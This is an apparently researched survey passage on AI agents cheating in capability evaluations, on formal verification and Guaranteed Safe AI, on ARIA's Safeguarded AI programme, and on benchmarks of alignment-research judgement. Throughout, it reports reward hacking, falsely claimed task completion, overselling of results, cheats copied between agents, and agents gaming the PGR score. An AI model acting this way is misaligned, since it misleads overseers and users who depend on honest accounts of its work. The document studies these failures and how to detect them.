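*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the rates of attempted cheating for five models on cybersecurity tasks. They ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. The models did not always answer honestly when asked whether they had cheated, and reading their reasoning did not reveal every case.

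### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Runs with cheating | Apparently successful runs on tasks over eight hours | At least 16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Not a share of runs | 90th percentile rises 27 points per tenfold length |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | All runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |
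| AISI | Runs with attempted cheating | All runs on cybersecurity tasks | 7.8% to 14.1% |

The figures in the table count different things, so they don't show that cheating fell from 16% in the spring to 0.8% in December. METR's figure leaves out failed runs. If half of all runs appeared to succeed, 16% of the successes would be 8% of all runs. AISI would count an agent that tried to cheat and failed, but METR would not. An agent that honestly built a database with a bug in it would raise only the *SpecBench* figure.

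The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Bowkis and colleagues cite results for coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly. On these, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Such tasks show what a model does when it is stuck, but they overstate how often it cheats in ordinary work.

Comparisons within Gray Swan's list are much fairer, because every model faced the same scenarios. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the choice of model can matter a great deal to a company that commissions software. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of the work people give to agents.

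Most of these figures also depend on a person or a model noticing the cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) calls both unreliable and instead builds known opportunities to cheat into each task, so that a program can record when an agent takes one. The resulting count is reliable for the planted opportunities, but an agent that cheats in another way could still go unnoticed.

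When agents work in teams, catching one agent's cheat may not stop others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% still cheated, and most copied a cheat that was merely labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An overseer who rejects work for cheating should therefore also remove it from the record that other agents read.

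### Software that comes with a proof

A proof could close the gap between visible and hidden tests, because it covers every combination of features that the specification mentions. Until recently, the obstacle was the amount of work a proof required. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, its developers finished proving that its C code meets its specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines, for a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. It took roughly 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

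The developers of seL4 state that its proof assumes the hardware works as described, a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct, the start-up code sets the machine up properly, and the kernel handles the processor's caches correctly. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate treatment, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The original proof also assumed the C compiler was correct, but later work removed that assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The proof still does not cover leaks through the timing of operations. This list is short and specific enough for an engineer to examine each item, which a passing test report does not allow.

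AI systems are making proofs much easier to produce. A 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications tested *vericoding*, in which a model receives a specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's automatic solver fills in many proof steps, which probably explains much of the difference. On an older test, where models only had to get existing Dafny programs verified, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

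Those figures are out of date. In 2026, Claude, working under supervision, wrote a working proof checker called Con-leche and proved that it meets a demanding specification.

The vericoding scores start from a supplied specification, so they don't show whether that specification matches what the user wanted. The closest figure comes from mathematics, where Buzzard found that the Lean code missed the main result for about 13% of the OpenAI theorems that came with code. The rate for software could well be higher, because a mathematician can compare a formal statement with a published theorem, while a company ordering a payroll tool may have only a few written paragraphs and its staff's memory of the last meeting.

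Programs can catch some of these gaps. One check is whether the specification allows two different outputs for the same input. The first sorting specification fails this check because it allows both [] and [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2]. Another check is whether the specification rejects programs written to be wrong. But only someone who knows what the user wanted can find a mistake such as requiring descending order instead of ascending, because that specification allows only one answer and rejects the empty list, so it can pass both checks.

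### Is code for an experiment a crisp task?

Bowkis and colleagues classify writing experiment code as a crisp task. AI agents now write much of the code for AI safety research. If the task is crisp, people can leave it to the agents and concentrate on interpreting the results.

There is a good case that writing code for an experiment is not a crisp task. Leike's original example of a crisp coding task was a programming competition, where an automatic judge compares the program's answers with known ones. Code for an experiment looks similar but has no such judge, because researchers run experiments when they do not know the answer.

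Take research on whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers and measure how much of the difference between the two it makes up, a figure called *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (trained score − weak score) / (strong score − weak score).

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers. With a new technique, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers and scores 70%, so the PGR is 50%. Now suppose the technique also makes the model leave 6% of the questions blank, and the scoring code counts blanks as correct. The measured score becomes 76% and the PGR 80%. The automatic tests all pass because they check only that the data loads, the training finishes and the score lies between 0 and 100. The researchers would then trust a technique that performs much worse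 than they think.

A written specification could have prevented this error, but researchers discover many requirements only while writing the code. For example, they may find that the data contains very few examples of an important category, or that the arithmetic becomes unstable for large models. A formal specification would define such a task precisely, but most safety research is empirical, and few of its questions can be stated that precisely in advance.

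The two positions are closer than they seem, since Bowkis and colleagues concede that apparently crisp tasks involve many judgement calls about details. Part of the disagreement also comes from not separating whether experts would agree on a judgement from how much work it takes to make. Almost any expert who saw the line that counts blanks as correct would agree that it is a bug, so that part of the task is crisp by the test of expert agreement, even though the bug may be hard to find. But experts could reasonably disagree about whether it is fair to leave blanks out of the total, which would give a score of about 74% and a PGR of about 72%. Checking experiment code against its purpose therefore includes some fuzzy judgements and some crisp ones that take a lot of work.

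Mistakes often come to light as research continues, as defenders of automation can point out, but some kinds are more likely to be found than others. Researchers look hard for a bug when a promising technique fails, and less hard when it succeeds, so bugs that make results look better are more likely to go unnoticed. Bugs that make a good technique look useless can also last for years if nobody expected the technique to work.

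Agents' own reports of their work are not dependable either. The Docent team, using Claude Opus 5 as the judge and people for spot checks, found agents overselling their work in 34.7% of transcripts in the SWE-chat collection, but in only 5.7% of internal transcripts from Transluce, an AI research organisation. The rate evidently depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports the same habit, mainly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. When the user asked whether the agent had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

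### Can automatic checkers replace a reader?

Having people read the code is a less reliable remedy than it seems, as Spinellis (2026) explains in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. Programmers who change an unfamiliar program by hand soon find out whether they understand it, because their changes fail if they don't. Someone reviewing AI-written code that has already passed its tests gets no such signal and can approve the code while wrongly believing they understand it. People tend to overestimate how well they can explain how something works, and they check less carefully when an automatic system has made a recommendation. AI-written code also tends to look plausible even where it is wrong.

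There is also far too much code for experts to read all of it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described stages of automation in which people gradually stop reviewing code and instead improve the specifications and context they give the AI. He wrote that Anthropic was at the third stage and moving towards the fourth. This approach relies on automated review and isolated test environments, so it needs checkers good enough to replace human reviewers.

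According to Redwood Research, a separate AI reviewer that is told not to trust the agent's own description gives a reasonable picture of the agent's work in straightforward cases. Redwood Research gives a 70% chance that the problems it describes will shrink greatly within a year, and a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. It expects similar problems to persist on work that is very difficult to check, where experts often disagree. The low rates that Gray Swan reports for the newest OpenAI models fit the optimistic part of this forecast, although they come from a different set of tasks.

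Redwood Research found that the reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them what kind to look for, and that a misleading write-up sometimes convinces them even when they have been told. Runs that cheat and overstate their results can get better reviews than runs that accomplish more.

In October 2026 Meta released HackBench, which tests whether a model can find the exact commands with which a research agent cheated. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes 169 records of agents at work. In 41 of them the cheating was real, and in the other 128 the researchers had inserted it. A typical record is more than a million characters long and contains a single cheating command. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. Muse Wonder came second with 61.47, and every other model scored below 53. Some raised many false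 alarms, while others missed much of the cheating.

These scores somewhat understate how useful the models are as checkers. An overseer often only needs to know that a run deserves a closer look, which is easier than naming the command. The test also did not include the strongest models of November 2026. But a score of 65 is too low to justify accepting a safety result only because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong with the code.

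Until the checkers improve, researchers can choose which code to read themselves. In the PGR example, the error was in the scoring code, which may be 50 lines in a project of 20,000. Two people can read those lines closely, work out a few scores by hand and leave the code that draws the charts to the tests.

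## Guaranteed Safe AI: a proposal to make proof the main form of oversight

Some researchers want developers to prove AI systems safe before anyone relies on them to drive cars or balance power grids, or at least to prove an upper limit on the chance of harm. Closely reading 50 lines of scoring code can protect an experiment, but it can't provide a guarantee for such systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

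Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is favourable to their case, though, because an engineer can calculate the load on a beam much more precisely than anyone can calculate how a chatbot's advice will affect the person who follows it.

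### No AI can prove a falsehood

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the bolder argument, in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only way to guarantee control over AI systems far more intelligent than people. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. People could therefore use an untrusted AI's program or plan if it came with a proof that it follows certain rules.

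This extends proof-carrying code from software to physical machines. A graphics chip would run only programs that came with a proof of safety, and a DNA synthesiser would fill only orders that came with one. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software, the data centre, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof, so the plot could fail at any stage.

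How well a proof protects a system depends on the rule being proved. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This rule would have been useful against the XZ backdoor, because nobody could have proved that a server with the backdoor followed it. But the rule would not stop a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro also mention that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros, so even a lock proven to open only with the correct code would have opened for anyone who tried eight zeros.

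They expect that most of the powerful systems people eventually deploy will not be neural networks, which look "far too messy" to verify easily. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code. In a toy case from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. Researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Extracting a verifiable program from a chatbot would be much harder, because a chatbot's tasks lack the exact, agreed specification that addition has.

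### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, and their proposal can apply to neural networks. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

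Without a world model, a developer can prove things only about the system's inputs and outputs, for instance that a car never turns its wheels by more than 30 degrees. To prove that the car never hits a cyclist, the developer also needs a description of roads, cars and cyclists.

In symbols, let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, and let *m* be the world model. The specification ψ gives every pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. If that number is the probability of driving for an hour without a collision, the verifier might have to show that

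ψ(π, *m*) ≥ 0.999999.

The guarantee therefore applies to the policy's behaviour in the modelled world. When an event's probability is unknown, the model can include a set of possible values, and the guarantee must hold for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide. The table gives three levels for each.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
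|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests with a known limit on what they have not covered | A proof short enough for people to read |

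A single system can combine levels. Its designers might model the sensors very rigorously and the people around it much more loosely.

### What a proof about a car would establish

One of the proposal's examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a ranked set of rules, and its world model covers the other vehicles, the weather and the people nearby. A much simpler case, with invented numbers, shows what a proof could establish.

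Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the one behind must never hit the one in front. The world model makes three assumptions. The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The car behind starts to brake within half a second of that, without speeding up first. Its own brakes achieve at least 6 m/s². The stopping distances are then

car in front: at least 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

car behind: at most 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 43.3 m.

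A gap of 18.4 metres is therefore always enough. The proof covers every way the driver in front might brake within the limit, so nobody has to predict what the driver will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, as a set of possible behaviours, because an accurate and readable model of a human mind may be impossible.

If the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the car behind needs up to 76.7 metres to stop, so a safe gap would be almost 52 metres. With a gap of only 18.4 metres, it could crash even though the proof contains no mistake. The proof also assumes that the sensors measure the gap correctly.

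Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the model's assumptions while the system runs. If one fails, a simpler backup controller takes over, since a moving car can't be safely switched off. The monitor has to detect ice early, because by the time the car starts to skid, the gap may already be too small.

### Is any world model accurate enough?

A road is fairly easy to model, but Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worried that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

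In the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answered that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter objected that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Scientists fill such gaps with measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues concede the point that matters most for safety, which is that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Goertzel's worry therefore seems much less serious than the gaps in biology.

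DNA synthesis shows how much the choice of guarantee matters. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious examples, an AI system approves an order only if it can verify that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. The world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critic said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may well shorten that, but this guarantee is clearly not available now. As with malware, recognising known threats is far easier than certifying that something is harmless, so a synthesiser that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens is much more realistic. A program can check for those pathogens by comparing each order with a list.

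Omohundro's best reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever exists. Programmers who write code for a strict type checker already do this. This approach works less well for a system's surroundings, since nobody can redesign the human body, for example, to make it easier to model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a developer has proved that a policy is safe in the model for *n* steps, it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

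(1 − ε)*ⁿ*.

With one step per second and ε at one in a million, this gives at least 99.6% for an hour, but the lower bound falls to practically zero for a year of continuous use. The policy may still be safe over that year, because an error in the model doesn't necessarily cause an accident, but the formula no longer provides any assurance. ε is also an estimate, which has to come from observing the world.

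"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that any approach to AI safety rests on assumptions, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, so a regulator can challenge them. This is probably the strongest argument for building world models, even imperfect ones.

A weaker argument in the proposal is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the system's own model might be impossible for people to read. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every action the system might take.

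### A formal definition of harm

A specification that forbids harm needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one based on cause and effect. Every outcome gets a score between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default score for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if

- the outcome scores below the default, and
- a different action would have led to a better outcome.

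Suppose a medical AI recommends a drug and the patient's outcome scores 0.6, when another drug would have led to a score of 0.9. The recommendation caused harm if the default outcome is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. The medical facts don't settle which default is right, so someone has to decide what counts as normal. Dalrymple and colleagues present this definition of harm as a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

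A developer might use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints from patients. But an AI system that tries to reduce complaints could do so by making it harder to complain. The better the system is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be.

Even harm between computers is hard to specify. A commenter under Dickson's post thought it realistic to prove that a program does what its owner wants. Proving that it never damages anything else is harder, because a series of normal requests might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server, and no proof checker contains a description of every server on the internet.

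Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Such a specification might allow a program to contact only a single named server, but the owner would still have to trust that server to handle whatever the program sends it.

### Proving properties of neural networks

Most of today's powerful AI systems are neural networks, so a verifier has to deal with them somehow. The most common property that researchers prove directly is *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. For an image *x* and a small number δ, the claim is:

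for every image *x*′ in which each pixel differs from *x* by at most δ, the network gives *x*′ the same label as *x*.

There are far too many such images to test, so a verifier calculates limits on what each part of the network can output. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, a function called ReLU. Take a tiny network that computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1.

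Each unit can output at most 1, so a quick calculation gives *y* ≤ 2. That limit is correct but higher than necessary, because only one unit can be active at a time. If the verifier checks positive and negative *x* separately, it finds the exact limit, *y* ≤ 1. But every unit may double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Good verifiers avoid most of these cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 ReLU units, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. They also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general. Since then, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024, and its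 developers report that it can handle image networks with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and this size is part of the difficulty. Local robustness is also a weak property, because a network that mistakes a bus for a bicycle is perfectly robust around that image if it makes the same mistake on every similar image.

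It can be easier to prove something about the whole system than about the network inside it. Suppose a neural controller keeps a machine near a target temperature. Each second, the deviation *x* from the target becomes *x*/2 + *u*, where *u* is the controller's correction, and a simple limiter keeps *u* between −1 and 1. If the deviation starts between −2 and 2, then *x*/2 is between −1 and 1, so the next deviation is also between −2 and 2. The deviation therefore never leaves that range, whatever the network outputs.

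The range from −2 to 2 is a *certificate*, something easy to check once found. Finding one by hand for a real power grid may be hopeless. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a plan for a British research programme, suggests training a neural network to find the certificate and letting a small, trusted program check it.

The developer can also leave the network unverified and check each output before anyone uses it, as Lean does with an AI-written proof. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow this. It is the most practical option for large language models, provided someone can specify what a good output is.

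### Why honesty has no agreed specification

Tegmark and Omohundro write that people who want to be sure their AI never lies should run only versions that provably obey that rule. But nobody has an agreed way to state the rule formally. One attempt would be:

for every prompt and every claim *p*, if the system's reply asserts *p*, then the system believes *p*.

Neither "asserts" nor "believes" has a definition that a program can apply to a neural network. A reply can mislead through a hint or an omission without asserting anything false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that reliably extracting beliefs from a system is difficult when nobody understands how it works. Anthropic had this difficulty when it investigated its models' intrusions, and it had to withdraw strong claims about what Claude had believed.

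Requiring every claim to be true would avoid the word "believes", but the verifier would need a model of everything the system might discuss, and an honest mistake would count as a lie.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a compromise, in which a trained network represents a concept that people cannot write down. A developer might train one to recognise lies and then prove that the system never produces a reply that this network flags. Even if the proof were valid, its usefulness would depend on how well the network recognises lies, which people would have to judge from examples.

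### What ARIA has done with the idea

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as intended applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications.

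ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop specialised AI for the programme, but later cancelled this part of the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs instead.

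It also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems, although existing projects could finish. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

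The results so far are mostly preparatory. ARIA highlights a team working on medicine supply that interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. The team is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. This work is useful, but it doesn't yet demonstrate that a guarantee holds up in a working supply chain.

ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress, and Ammann still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The change may also be a concession to the critics, since software is much easier to model than a hospital or an economy. Cybersecurity is urgent, and the evidence for the method is strongest there. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter by Ammann, describes a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced verified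 flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including software for a crewed helicopter.

### What proofs could cover today

Proponents and critics agree most about software components with a narrow purpose. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. The critic in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work. Omohundro's aim is also fairly limited. He said under Dickson's post that he was focused on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. A commenter welcomed this as a useful supplement, but pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure.

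Proofs can also cover some machine controllers if engineers understand the surroundings well and a monitor checks the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the further example of computer chips that work only in permitted places or for a limited time. Even they describe the specification for a general-purpose chatbot as a serious unsolved problem. People would still have to judge a safety assessment that rests on experiments, because there is no agreed formal statement for the verifier to prove.

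Even in cybersecurity, ARIA does not rely on proof alone. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete and may omit a real method of attack. So for one week of each eight-week project cycle, an independent team tries to break the verified software.

The call also excludes attacks that trick people, tamper with the software supply chain or exploit a badly configured system. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The XZ backdoor was a supply chain attack, and Anthropic's models reached real companies because of a configuration mistake. Even a verified container for AI agents gives no protection if a similar mistake leaves the agents running outside it.

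## Judging alignment research: proposals on which experts disagree

A safety assessment based on experiments depends on which experiments people chose to run. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have more ideas than they can pursue, so they write proposals and choose among them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often experienced researchers agree about such proposals and how well AI models predict their preferences. At first the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

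### The design of TASTE

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Baig and colleagues based most of the questions on real proposals for an Anthropic fellowship, in which one or two people spend four months on a project. One of Claude's proposals was to test whether an AI trying to get past a monitoring system does better if it can observe the system's side effects, such as delays.

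Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three, scored each proposal from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the work of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their own confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the first researcher's discussion.

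| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, and only the researchers who were still strongly confident afterwards clearly did better than chance. The 68% is the highest figure in the table and comes from about 60 comparisons, so it may be partly luck. But discussion did more than average out two people's errors. When Baig and colleagues averaged the first scores of confident researchers and their partners, agreement was 57%.

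The benchmark includes only clear cases. A researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and score them at least two points apart, and no proposal could appear more than ten times. That left 92 comparisons among 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate expert accuracy at 77%, the share of these labels that the other researchers' scores matched.

The filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the benchmark easier than real project selection. A committee with money for five projects has to choose between the fifth and sixth best, and the filter removes those comparisons.

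### Preferences and truth

Each label records which of two proposals one researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the projects, so nobody knows which would have taught people more. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and in 16 comparisons most of the other researchers' scores favoured the other proposal. The 77% therefore measures agreement between people. A model would lose marks for disagreeing with the ten researchers even if its judgement were better than all of theirs, and it would gain marks for copying a mistake they shared.

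Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause, so the following shares are approximate. In about a third, somebody had misread the proposal, both researchers found the text confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. More time or expertise could resolve most of those. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. An experiment could in principle settle these, but often it would be the one they were deciding whether to fund.

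In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple first check on whether attacks that bypass a model's safeguards leave detectable traces, but the other thought the idea was unoriginal. Each understood the other's reasons, and they agreed to disagree. More information about the proposal would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

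The 19 AI models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5). With only 92 comparisons, a model that guesses will often score 45% or 55%, and if 19 models guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% about half the time. Fable 5's result is probably more than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as the model spent more effort on reasoning, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

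Some of the gap between models and people may be easy to close. Raters were told not to reward a proposal for how well it answered the original question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, five models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question. With only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers per model. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner, which the models could not do. On the 52 comparisons without the four most repeated proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. Developers have also released stronger models since the study.

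An informal trial by Baig and colleagues should also make people modest about their own judgement. In December 2025 they used AI to write 40 proposals and entered the two they thought best in the fellowship's real selection round. The selectors did not notice that an AI had written them, and ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

### Research that a program can score

Researchers can avoid many of these disagreements by choosing a problem with a measurable result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 1 if the strong model closes the whole gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a total cost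 of about $18,000.

That is a very large improvement on a real research problem. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, stresses that the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are not as neat. The agents developed their methods on a task about which chatbot replies people prefer. When the team applied the methods to other tasks, the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another did well on mathematics but made results on code worse. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

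The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak model. On the coding task, one ran the programs to see which worked. Wen and colleagues detected and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks.

PGR also does not measure how well the test problem represents the real one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI more capable than they are. A method might score well because of something specific to two small language models, and its PGR would not show this. One commenter on an essay by Leike doubted that PGR captures the hard part of the problem at all. People have to settle whether the test problem is a good substitute by argument, at least until they have more capable systems to test.

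The later paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reduced some of these weaknesses. Its agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Each agent trained a small model to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A separate benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement generalised. The top method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten problems. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so the quality of the research depends heavily on the people who choose the benchmarks.

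Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. The comparison favours the agents, both because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Anthropic adds that even the study's open-ended audits only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements persist after extensive further training.

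### Choosing an experiment and choosing a question

*TasteVal* (2026) measures something closer to research judgement. A model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent handles the code. The score compares how much computing power the model and human experts need to make the same progress. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

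Claude Opus 5, the previous version, scored 51% on TASTE, but the two benchmarks measure different abilities, and a model can score excellently on *TasteVal* while still guessing on TASTE. In *TasteVal*, the question is already fixed, and the tasks are deliberately easy to verify and give quick feedback, so a model that picks a poor experiment soon finds out and can try another. In TASTE, a model has to say which question is worth four months of somebody's time without seeing any results.

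The difference matters for forecasts. If the *TasteVal* score reflects judgement in frontier AI research generally, and the trend continues, then entering the score in one existing forecasting model moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Deciding whether the score does reflect this also requires human judgement.

*rTaste* (2026) found a similar division when it asked models to propose small experiments inspired by recent papers. Most of the experiments were sound, but few opened a new direction. Most either tested the paper itself or extended it in a way that many researchers would have suggested. Sound experiments that cost a few dollars each are useful, especially in a field where people rarely repeat one another's work, but a laboratory that relied on them would still need someone to choose its research directions.

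### Three ways to evaluate research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), groups research by how people can evaluate it.

- In *number-go-up* research, they check whether a precise measure improved. PGR is an example.
- In *normal science*, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because its methods of checking are strong and well established.
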